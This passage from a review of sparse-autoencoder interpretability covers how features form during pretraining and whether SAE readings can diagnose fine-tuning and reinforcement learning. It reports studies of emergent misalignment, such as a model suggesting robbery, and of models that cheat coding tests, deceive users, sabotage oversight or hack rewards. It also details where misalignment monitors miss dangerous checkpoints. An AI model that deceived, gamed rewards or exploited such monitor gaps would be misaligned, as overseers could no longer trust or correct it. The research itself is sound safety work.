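| SAE trained on the final checkpoint | 79% there, but fails on early checkpoints | 1,088 | Yes |
| Separate SAE for each of 32 checkpoints | 73 to 82% | 925 to 1,150 | Only with matching |
| Shared dictionary | 78% overall | About 204 | Yes |

The shared dictionary explained nearly as much as the separate SAEs while using about a fifth as many active features. It had as many weights as the 32 separate SAEs together, but it made three times as many passes over the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. When Ge and colleagues used matching settings on hidden activations, crosscoders and separate SAEs had similar accuracy and sparsity. The sparsity advantage may therefore be specific to output weights or to this training setup.

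A shared dictionary that explains 78% of the variation can still leave out information the model needs. When He and colleagues replaced Pythia-160M's final output weights with its reconstruction, the loss rose by 3.76 per token. A larger shared dictionary, with 24,576 features, explained 92% of the variation.

The choice of checkpoints can also change the result. In a model with a billion weights, 24% of the shared features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

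### What happens during pretraining

Most of these studies use Pythia because its developers released 154 checkpoints from each model's 143,000 training steps. The studies all find that the first 1% of training is unusually active, but their results differ on how long features last.

#### Loss falls before most features form

In Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, most features start to form around step 1,000, after the steepest fall in the loss. Before that, the model mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The early loss approaches the lowest value possible with these statistics alone, so the model has to use more context to lower it further. A smaller group of features exists from the start and gradually fades. These features exist because even random weights respond differently to different words.

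This timing doesn't prove that the new features cause the later fall in loss. The evidence is stronger for individual skills. To complete "The teachers near the desk are", a model must match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Deleting a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance on such sentences, and keeping only those features restored it. Ge and colleagues tested only simple tasks like this one.

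More complex features tend to form later, though the trend is weak. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most of those that detect a repeated sequence appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 features that a language model rated for complexity, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

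Xu and colleagues measured how gradually features form. They took the 25 inputs that most activate a feature at the end of training and computed, at each checkpoint,

progress = average similarity among those inputs − average similarity among random inputs

The similarities are cosines between hidden activations. If the average similarity is 0.6 for the chosen inputs and 0.2 for random ones, progress is the difference, 0.4. Features for single words scored highly from the start, while scores for broader concepts mostly rose smoothly. Ge and colleagues found both sudden and gradual growth, so many features may start forming at about the same time without appearing all at once.

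The timing could depend on Pythia's training schedule, because the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, ends at step 1,430. The output weights also reorganise most between steps 512 and 1,600, according to He and colleagues. In models with 31 million weights, halving the warm-up did not change when the output features peaked, but making the output layer learn four times faster did. This is evidence against the warm-up as an explanation, although they trained each version only once and did not test hidden-layer features.

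Hidden activations can also show progress before the model's answers do. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model still chose the verb form at chance level. That was before step 1,000, when most of the crosscoder features start to form. The two studies examined different layers, but the gap suggests that a labelled probe may detect some information before an unsupervised dictionary has a feature for it.

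#### How many features survive?

Ge and colleagues found that most features that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because 11 of their 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%.

Stecher and colleagues found much more turnover. They divided the features alive at step 1,000 into quarters by the entropy of their activity. In the smaller model, 43% of the features in the highest-entropy quarter could be traced without a break to the end of training, compared with 0.6% in the lowest-entropy quarter.

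A crosscoder's shared code probably makes features seem to last longer than they do, while separate SAEs probably make some features seem to disappear when they haven't. The matching method also has less data on features that are active on few tokens, which may explain some of the gap between the quarters.

Stecher and colleagues also report that features appear, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. But their first two checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, while the later ones are 9,000 to 40,000 steps apart. If faulty matching produced the same number of false births in every comparison, the rate per step would still be 28 times higher in the first interval. The figure of 40 is therefore weak evidence of a real burst by itself, though the survival figures don't depend on this calculation.

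About 50 features in each model had lineages that stayed stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Most were already present at step 1,000. To test their importance, the researchers deleted them together and compared the effect with that of deleting a similar number of less stable features with a similar structural role.

| | Rise in loss, stable features | Rise in loss, less stable features |
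|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The difference is clear in the larger model, but the intervals overlap in the smaller one.

#### Do their directions settle?

A feature's direction keeps changing after its meaning seems to have settled. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, directions before step 1,000 are almost perpendicular to those after it. The directions then turn more slowly, and the final ones still resemble those just after step 1,000. Xu and colleagues also found that features' directions kept changing after the text that most activated them had stopped changing, and settled only late in training.

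Stecher and colleagues also report that the inputs a feature responds to stabilize before its direction does. Their selection method partly guarantees this, because they picked features whose activations stayed correlated between checkpoints without requiring the same of their directions.

A further experiment replaced the final directions of Pythia-160M's 51 stable features with their directions from step 1,000 and left everything else at the final checkpoint unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as deleting the features did. Because of this drift, someone who saved a feature's direction early in training and used it to steer the finished model could push the activations the wrong way, even if the feature had kept its meaning.

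#### Changes that accuracy doesn't show

Features can also change while a model's test scores stay level. Pythia-1B reached over 90% accuracy on subject–verb agreement after 4 billion tokens of training, and its accuracy then stayed roughly constant up to 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues found that the features behind this performance kept changing. Early features responded to particular word endings such as "-ans" or to the word "woman", while later ones responded to grammatical groups, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs.

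During the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared between languages replaced some single-language features. Sharing increased most among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from punctuation.

These results suggest that SAEs can add information once a benchmark has levelled off. But the researchers named the features by hand, and their crosscoder loss includes the penalty that can make old features look new, so some features that seem specific to a late checkpoint may have existed earlier in a weaker form.

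#### Features that move between layers

A tracker that reads only one layer can also lose a feature because the model now represents it in another. Järve and colleagues looked for features moving between layers in a small 12-layer vision transformer. They trained it for 300 passes over ImageNet and repeated the study on a smaller dataset with ten broad classes. For each feature, they built a grid showing how closely it matched the activations at every layer and checkpoint, then tracked the layer where the match was centred.

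Features moved between layers most often early in training, usually towards earlier layers. Where this movement was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At any starting point, at most 4% of features moved more than one layer deeper. Features in the deeper layers settled first. The share of features that responded mainly to a single image class rose from 8% after one pass to 33% at the end of training.

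These figures come from one small architecture and depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for "moved" and "stable". If language models behave similarly, researchers would need to check neighbouring layers before concluding that training had removed a feature.

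## Can sparse autoencoders show whether fine-tuning is going the intended way?

A tracker can show that a feature doubled in strength during training, but someone still has to decide whether that change was intended. This is easiest in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, because developers usually want a specific change and can compare the result with the original model.

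### What a diagnosis needs

To turn feature readings into a diagnosis, developers need five things:

1. A named expectation. They write down which features should rise and which should stay flat before they look at any readings.
2. A baseline reading from the original model. A second baseline, from a copy fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind, helps because any fine-tuning changes some features.
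3. A fixed set of inputs. If the text differs between readings, a feature can rise just because the text changed.
4. A threshold, based on how much the readings vary between ordinary runs.
5. A behavioural test that doesn't depend on the features.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model to admit when it doesn't know something. The developers expect an "admits uncertainty" feature to become more active, while a feature for agreeing with the user should stay flat. They measure the average activation of both on the same 200 prompts.

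| | Original model | Harmless fine-tuning | Fine-tuning to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Admits uncertainty" | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| "Agrees with the user" | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Repeated harmless runs differ by at most 0.03, so the developers set the threshold at 0.10 above the harmless run. The target feature is 0.28 above the harmless run, as they hoped, but the unwanted feature is 0.18 above it. If they monitored only the target feature, they would think the run had succeeded. To test behaviour, they give both the original and the new model false claims from users. The original accepts 8% of the claims and the new model accepts 31%, which confirms the problem. In many of the training examples, the assistant admitted uncertainty and then gave in to the customer.

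If the model had still accepted only 8% of the claims, the feature might have been an early sign of a behaviour that the test hadn't detected yet, or it might have had no effect on the answers. Steering with the feature would have helped to tell which.

Developers can act on readings taken during a training run, as Guide Labs could with Steerling-8B's concept metrics. Most of the evidence on SAEs and fine-tuning comes instead from saved checkpoints or finished models, where readings can explain a run but come too late to change it.

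### Intended learning: spatial features

A vision-language model converts an image into vectors that a language model processes alongside the text. Developers fine-tune the language model to use these vectors, so features that represent where things are in the picture would be a sign that the fine-tuning worked. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues looked for such features in LLaVA-More, a finished model built on Llama-3.1-8B, in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026). They used stage-wise model diffing, which carries an SAE from one stage of training to the next, and narrowed down the features in four steps.

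1. They started from existing SAEs for Llama and trained them further on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They used only the activations at text positions, where the SAEs left an average of 0.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 3.2% when they included the image positions.
2. They kept features that were active on questions about images and whose directions had turned the most. About 5% of more than a million features passed.
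3. Among these, they looked for features that were active more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind" than on questions in general.
4. They replaced each question with a generic request, such as one to describe the positions of the objects, and dropped the features that stopped responding.

To test whether the model used the remaining features, they deleted each feature's direction at the text positions. Deleting a feature for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on matching spatial questions and by 0.1 points on general questions. For the six features with the largest effects, accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points on spatial questions and by less than 1 point on general ones. Deleting random features from the same layers changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

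This is good evidence that the model relies on these directions for spatial questions. The size of the effect is probably overstated, because the researchers tested each feature on examples that activated it strongly and then listed the features with the largest losses. The generic request also mentions positions, so it doesn't fully rule out features that respond to spatial words.

There is less evidence that fine-tuning created the features. The original and adapted SAEs differ in both the model and the training text, so either could be the cause. The original stage-wise method uses extra SAEs to separate the two. The study also compares only the start and end points of one model's training, so it can't show when the features changed.

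### Unintended learning: OpenAI's persona features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Bad behaviour that appears across many topics after training on flawed data from a narrow one is called emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each subject. After training on bad car advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice didn't behave this way.

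#### Comparing features before and after

Wang and colleagues used one frozen SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They chose the base model because they expected the relevant concepts to have formed in pretraining. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and ranked the features by how much that average was higher in the fine-tuned model.

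They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers with at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models improved their behavior.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens a character who gives bad advice because that character makes the training answers more probable, and that the model also picks up the character's other behaviour. Across the models they fine-tuned on good and bad advice or code, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

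All of these readings came from models that had finished fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also point out that they already knew which behaviour to look for and could easily produce it. When they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading that list without knowing about the behaviour might have become suspicious, but would have had no behavioural test to check the features with.

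#### Did the signal come before the behaviour?

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions to see how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

This shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioural test, but not that it gives a warning earlier in a run, because the results for each proportion of bad data come from a separate, finished model. The model trained on 5% bad data never misbehaved on the test, and there is no evidence that it would have with more training on the same mixture. A developer who stopped every run when the feature reached that model's level would stop some whose models would pass the test.

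A second case better supports using a feature's activity as a warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests. The resulting model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests then found that the cheating model was more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. One of these behaviours was claiming results from tools that the model couldn't use. Steering with the toxic persona feature didn't increase it, and a separate "deception" feature worked much better. Higher activity in a feature can therefore be a reason to run more tests, even when it doesn't identify what is wrong.

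Monitoring only this feature can also miss problems. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on some human-written datasets made it partly incoherent, and it gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, yet the toxic persona feature was barely active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon.

#### Reversing it

Retraining reversed the emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead gave a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated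 good data seems to suppress the broad behaviour without fully undoing the narrow training that caused it.

#### The same method with stricter controls

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on finished versions of four open models. As a baseline, they used a copy of each model fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, to cancel out features that rise with any medical or legal training. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, and features for refusals and the assistant's identity fell.

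But most of the 200 features that rose the most had nothing to do with alignment. Many responded to the structure of a prompt or a conversation. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading the features' descriptions, and 20% of those candidates produced misaligned answers when used for steering. On three of the models, steering with random features from the same 200 produced average misalignment rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2 to 5% for the chosen features.

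How much a feature rose did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. A threshold on the rise alone would therefore flag many harmless features. Developers would need to decide which features matter by reading their descriptions and testing them, preferably before the run they want to monitor.

### Trait-space monitoring

A monitor has to measure a model repeatedly as it changes. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took measurements every ten steps, using seven directions they had chosen in advance. They also tested an SAE on the same runs, so their study is the most direct comparison of the two approaches.

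#### How the monitor works

The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each one, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five system prompts that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. Pairing each prompt with 30 questions gave 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. The trait's direction is the difference between the averages of these two sets, scaled to length one. They computed the directions once for each model, before fine-tuning.

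At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain how neural networks learn, and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompts. For trait direction d, average activation h at the current checkpoint and average activation h₀ before fine-tuning:

trait drift = (h·d − h₀·d) / ‖h₀‖

If d is (0.6, 0.8), h₀ is (10, 0) and h is (8, 1), the projection falls from 6 to 5.6, so the drift is −0.4 / 10 = −0.04. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses the seven drifts to predict the share of misaligned answers the model would give on a 72-question behavioural test. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

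To calibrate the monitor, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on four datasets, three times each, and ran the behavioural test at every checkpoint. They then fine-tuned the same models on three new datasets, which gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. At 217 of these checkpoints, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

#### Results

The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones. The table compares it with other readings. AUROC is the probability that a random dangerous checkpoint gets a higher prediction than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

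| Reading | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| SAE, linear predictor | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE, random forest | 40.1% | 2.0% | 0.963 |
| SAE, boosted decision trees | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |

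The monitor's accuracy depends on which directions it uses. With the same random forest, seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 44%. Three of the seven traits, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, gave the same number of errors as all seven, and honesty alone missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints.

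Harmless fine-tuning can also cause a lot of drift, so a diagnosis needs a harmless baseline for comparison. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones but only 21% as much predicted misalignment. Across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the checkpoints trained on dangerous advice and raised false alarms on 0.9% of those trained on safe answers.

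#### Timing

The monitor gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, 4 set off the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 afterwards. On average, the alarm came 0.4 training steps early. All five false alarms happened in runs that later crossed the threshold, so they may have been slightly early warnings.

These times are also imprecise because the test uses only one answer per question. If all 72 answers count, a checkpoint with four bad answers is classified as safe and one with five as dangerous, so a single answer can move the apparent start of the problem by at least one checkpoint.

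The monitor's main advantage is that it takes less computation than the behavioural test. It needs only one pass through the model for each of its 115 prompts, while the test needs 72 written answers and another model to grade them. Developers could read the activations often and run the full test only after an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues took readings throughout each run, which makes their study the closest of these to live monitoring. However, they scored the alarms against known results and don't report stopping or changing a run because of one.

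#### Where the monitor fails

The low error rates depend on calibration data that resembles the new data. The calibration set included bad medical advice, and two of the three new datasets contained bad financial or professional advice. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful-advice datasets from calibration but added the other datasets, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in harmful-advice runs. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%, and three of the four models had few or no dangerous checkpoints left to calibrate on.

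The main runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and recalibrating on that model reduced the misses to 9. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning started, and recalibration did not fix this. A developer would therefore have to produce some misaligned models on purpose before trusting the monitor on a new kind of run.

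### Was the 256-feature SAE a fair test?

The SAEs behind these results, which seem to count against SAE monitoring, had little in common with the ones that found the persona features. Nghiem and colleagues trained one for each model on a small sample of activations from before fine-tuning, which took a few seconds. SAEs normally have more features than the activations have dimensions, but each of these had 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, about a fifteenth as many. Vetter and colleagues used SAEs with at least 131,000 features.

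They also averaged the activations over the 115 prompts before encoding the average with the SAE. This tends to hide features that respond strongly to a few inputs, which are the features SAEs are meant to find. Suppose a feature's score before ReLU is 3 on one prompt in ten and −1 on the other nine. Encoding each prompt separately gives one activation of 3 and nine of zero, for an average of 0.3. Averaging first gives a score of −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature disappears. Wang and colleagues encoded first and averaged afterwards.

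Prediction was also harder with SAE features. Each model had only 156 calibration checkpoints, which is plenty for 7 inputs but very few for 256. Nobody had selected the relevant SAE features beforehand, whereas the trait directions came from prompts about alignment.

Even so, the SAE ranked checkpoints well. With boosted trees, its AUROC was 0.975, close to the trait monitor's 0.989. But its predictions were too low, so it missed 42% of dangerous checkpoints at the 6% threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more, though the researchers would have had to choose it from the calibration data for the test to be valid.

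The comparison therefore shows that a tiny, quickly trained SAE is a poor substitute for well-chosen directions, but it gives little evidence about large SAEs. A fairer test would use existing SAEs, encode each prompt separately, choose a few features from the calibration runs and keep everything else the same. Most of the material for this test already exists, because the SAEs that Vetter and colleagues used cover three of the four models.

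### Reinforcement learning

Feature readings could be especially useful in reinforcement learning, where the reward can rise for reasons that the developers didn't intend.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model with 1.5 billion weights at 13 checkpoints during training on maths problems. They trained one SAE on activations from all the checkpoints, then used it to analyse each one. Like a crosscoder, this SAE can be used only after the run has finished, but it represents each feature with the same direction at every checkpoint.

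About ten features changed substantially, mostly in the late layers. The features that rose respond to arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas, and breaks between steps. Some of those that fell respond to the objects and units in the problem.

The researchers graded each answer strictly, requiring the correct answer in the requested format, and leniently, ignoring the format. After reinforcement learning, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers in the right format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Adding the features that had risen to the original model, without any reinforcement learning, gave almost the same result, with 19.2% strict accuracy and 60.0% of answers in the right format. Adding random directions didn't have this effect.

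Judged by the strict score alone, the model seemed to be getting much better at maths, but it was mostly learning to present answers it could already find. The SAE features and the lenient grade both showed this. The lenient grade is far easier to obtain, but the SAE also identified which internal changes produced the gain. Another 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the model's maths.

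Du and colleagues say they trained the SAE on activations at the last token of each problem, but they interpreted its features on the text of the answers. This is a weakness because an SAE may be less reliable on a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

Features that separate rewarded answers from unrewarded ones can have the same problem as the strict score. Nagilla (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on answers sorted by reward and found features that separated good answers from bad ones. But 99% of the good answers had a boxed final result, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Three simple cues (the length, the box and whether the reasoning section had ended) already separated the groups fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70. An SAE trained without the reward learned no such features. A feature that rises with the reward may therefore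 only indicate that the answer is finished.

Other work compares finished models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Both versions share most of their features with the base model and differ mainly in the few features specific to one model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's learned use of external tools to one feature. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) follows reasoning features during reinforcement learning, using an SAE that encourages some features to stay stable across neighbouring tokens.

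Researchers can also use SAEs to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. They trained SAEs and classifiers on the versions fine-tuned on only one kind of data, then tested them on the versions fine-tuned on mixtures. The classifiers run on each token as the model generates it, but the models had already finished their fine-tuning, which was supervised.

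The estimated probability of hacking rose with the share of hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the monitor's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95 on the mixtures. But the classifiers had learned to distinguish two fine-tuned models whose training sets also differ in style and subject. They may partly be detecting traces of the dataset, which wouldn't help much in a reinforcement learning run without such a dataset.

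Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning directly by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. They also tracked deceptive behaviour step by step in a related model that learned to cheat on coding tests. But their SAE readings came from GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning, so the readings don't show whether the toxic persona feature would have risen first in the reinforcement learning runs.

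No published study seems to have used SAE readings to make decisions during a reinforcement learning run, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes something close. It uses an SAE to find unreliable features in a reward model, the network that scores answers during training. It then suggests monitoring those features while the language model trains, so that developers can step in before reward hacking grows.

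## How far can these readings be trusted?

Two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same activations, often don't learn the same features. This is a problem for a developer who pauses a training run because an SAE feature has become more active. That decision treats the SAE as a measuring instrument, so a second SAE should give a similar reading, which it can't do if it lacks the feature.

### Different seeds, different features

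A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two detectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two directions did too. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

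Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation marks. A single SAE therefore misses some features that people would understand.

These figures show how common false births and deaths can be when a monitor trains a separate SAE at every checkpoint. Under this matching rule, 58% of the features in the Pythia SAE would seem to die even if the model had not changed. Matching features by the inputs they respond to, as Stecher and colleagues did on Pythia, may give a different rate of false deaths, but researchers can measure it in the same way. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that each run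 found the same features.

A larger study had more reassuring results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The study used smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did and compared only the features' directions, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

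The unstable features also mattered less than the stable ones. Deleting them barely affected the SAE's reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many. Their labels mostly described word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides that region along different axes. Even with more training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

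Developers can therefore train several SAEs before a run and watch only the features that keep reappearing. But they may then miss rare behaviour, because the unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones).

#### How much data an SAE needs

Training an SAE at every checkpoint takes less compute if each one is trained on less data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Gemma-2-2B and counted matches by Paulo and Belrose's rule.

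| Tokens | Features matched, top-k rule | Features matched, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE's features have stabilized. In one loosely matched pair, the small SAE's feature responded to words about cancer and other diseases, while the reference feature it was paired with responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds wouldn't match perfectly either, so a 100% match is too high a target.

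These figures are directly relevant to the Pythia study by Stecher and colleagues, who trained each SAE on at most 256,000 activations, about a twentieth of the smallest budget in the table. Carrying one SAE forward avoids much of this problem.

### SAEs that barely learn

An SAE can score well on standard tests even when training has had little influence on its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the directions were fixed at random values, and in the second, the detectors were fixed at random values. In the third, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

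One test measured how well the single best feature could identify a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Another measured whether swapping features could edit one fact and leave others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

| | Variation explained | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
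| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random detectors | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of features also predicted when those features were active almost as accurately for the SAE kept near its random start (88%) as for the fully trained one (90%).

The paper's claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three seeds and several models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The third version is also less random than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given concept direction c, so the combination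 0.8r + 0.6c satisfies the constraint and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

Their experiment on synthetic data is harder to dismiss, because they built the activations from 3,200 known features and could check the SAEs' results against them. Some features were common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, which used the top-k rule, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model, but the result suggests that failing to find a rare concept with an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

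Readings from early checkpoints need particular care. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The model had learned nothing, yet automatic labels could still score highly. Few features reappeared across seeds, so training with a second seed can reveal a false discovery that a label score would miss.

### What a feature's reading leaves out

Even the fully trained SAE in the table above misses 15% of the variation in the activations. If a model starts to represent something new in that missing part, no feature's activation will rise. A frozen SAE is especially likely to miss new representations in this way.

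A concept can also be present in the reconstruction but divided among several features. In splitting, narrower features replace a broad one. In absorption, the broad feature remains but stops activating on inputs that a narrower feature covers. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

Suppose 30 of 100 test answers are flattering, and a feature for flattery is active on exactly those 30. By the next checkpoint, 40 answers are flattering, but the retrained SAE has a separate feature for flattering medical advice, which is active on 25 of them in place of the general feature. The general feature is now active on only 15, so its reading has halved even though flattery has risen by a third. More training data may not prevent this absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained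 on fewer tokens often showed less of it than the reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Developers can detect it by counting the labelled examples of flattery that the general feature misses.

Labels can also mislead, because researchers usually write them from the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on work at Google DeepMind, reports that, as a result, weak activations often don't fit the label and features that look interpretable miss many cases. A feature's average activation over a whole test set includes those weak activations, so it may rise because of text unrelated to the label.

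A clear label doesn't show that a feature is important either. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 most stable features of Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Deleting all 32 features with clear labels at once raised the loss by 0.001. Deleting the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text, raised it by 0.91 (95% interval 0.06 to 2.55). A monitor restricted to clearly labeled features could therefore miss most of what such a model depends on.

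### When the concept already has a name

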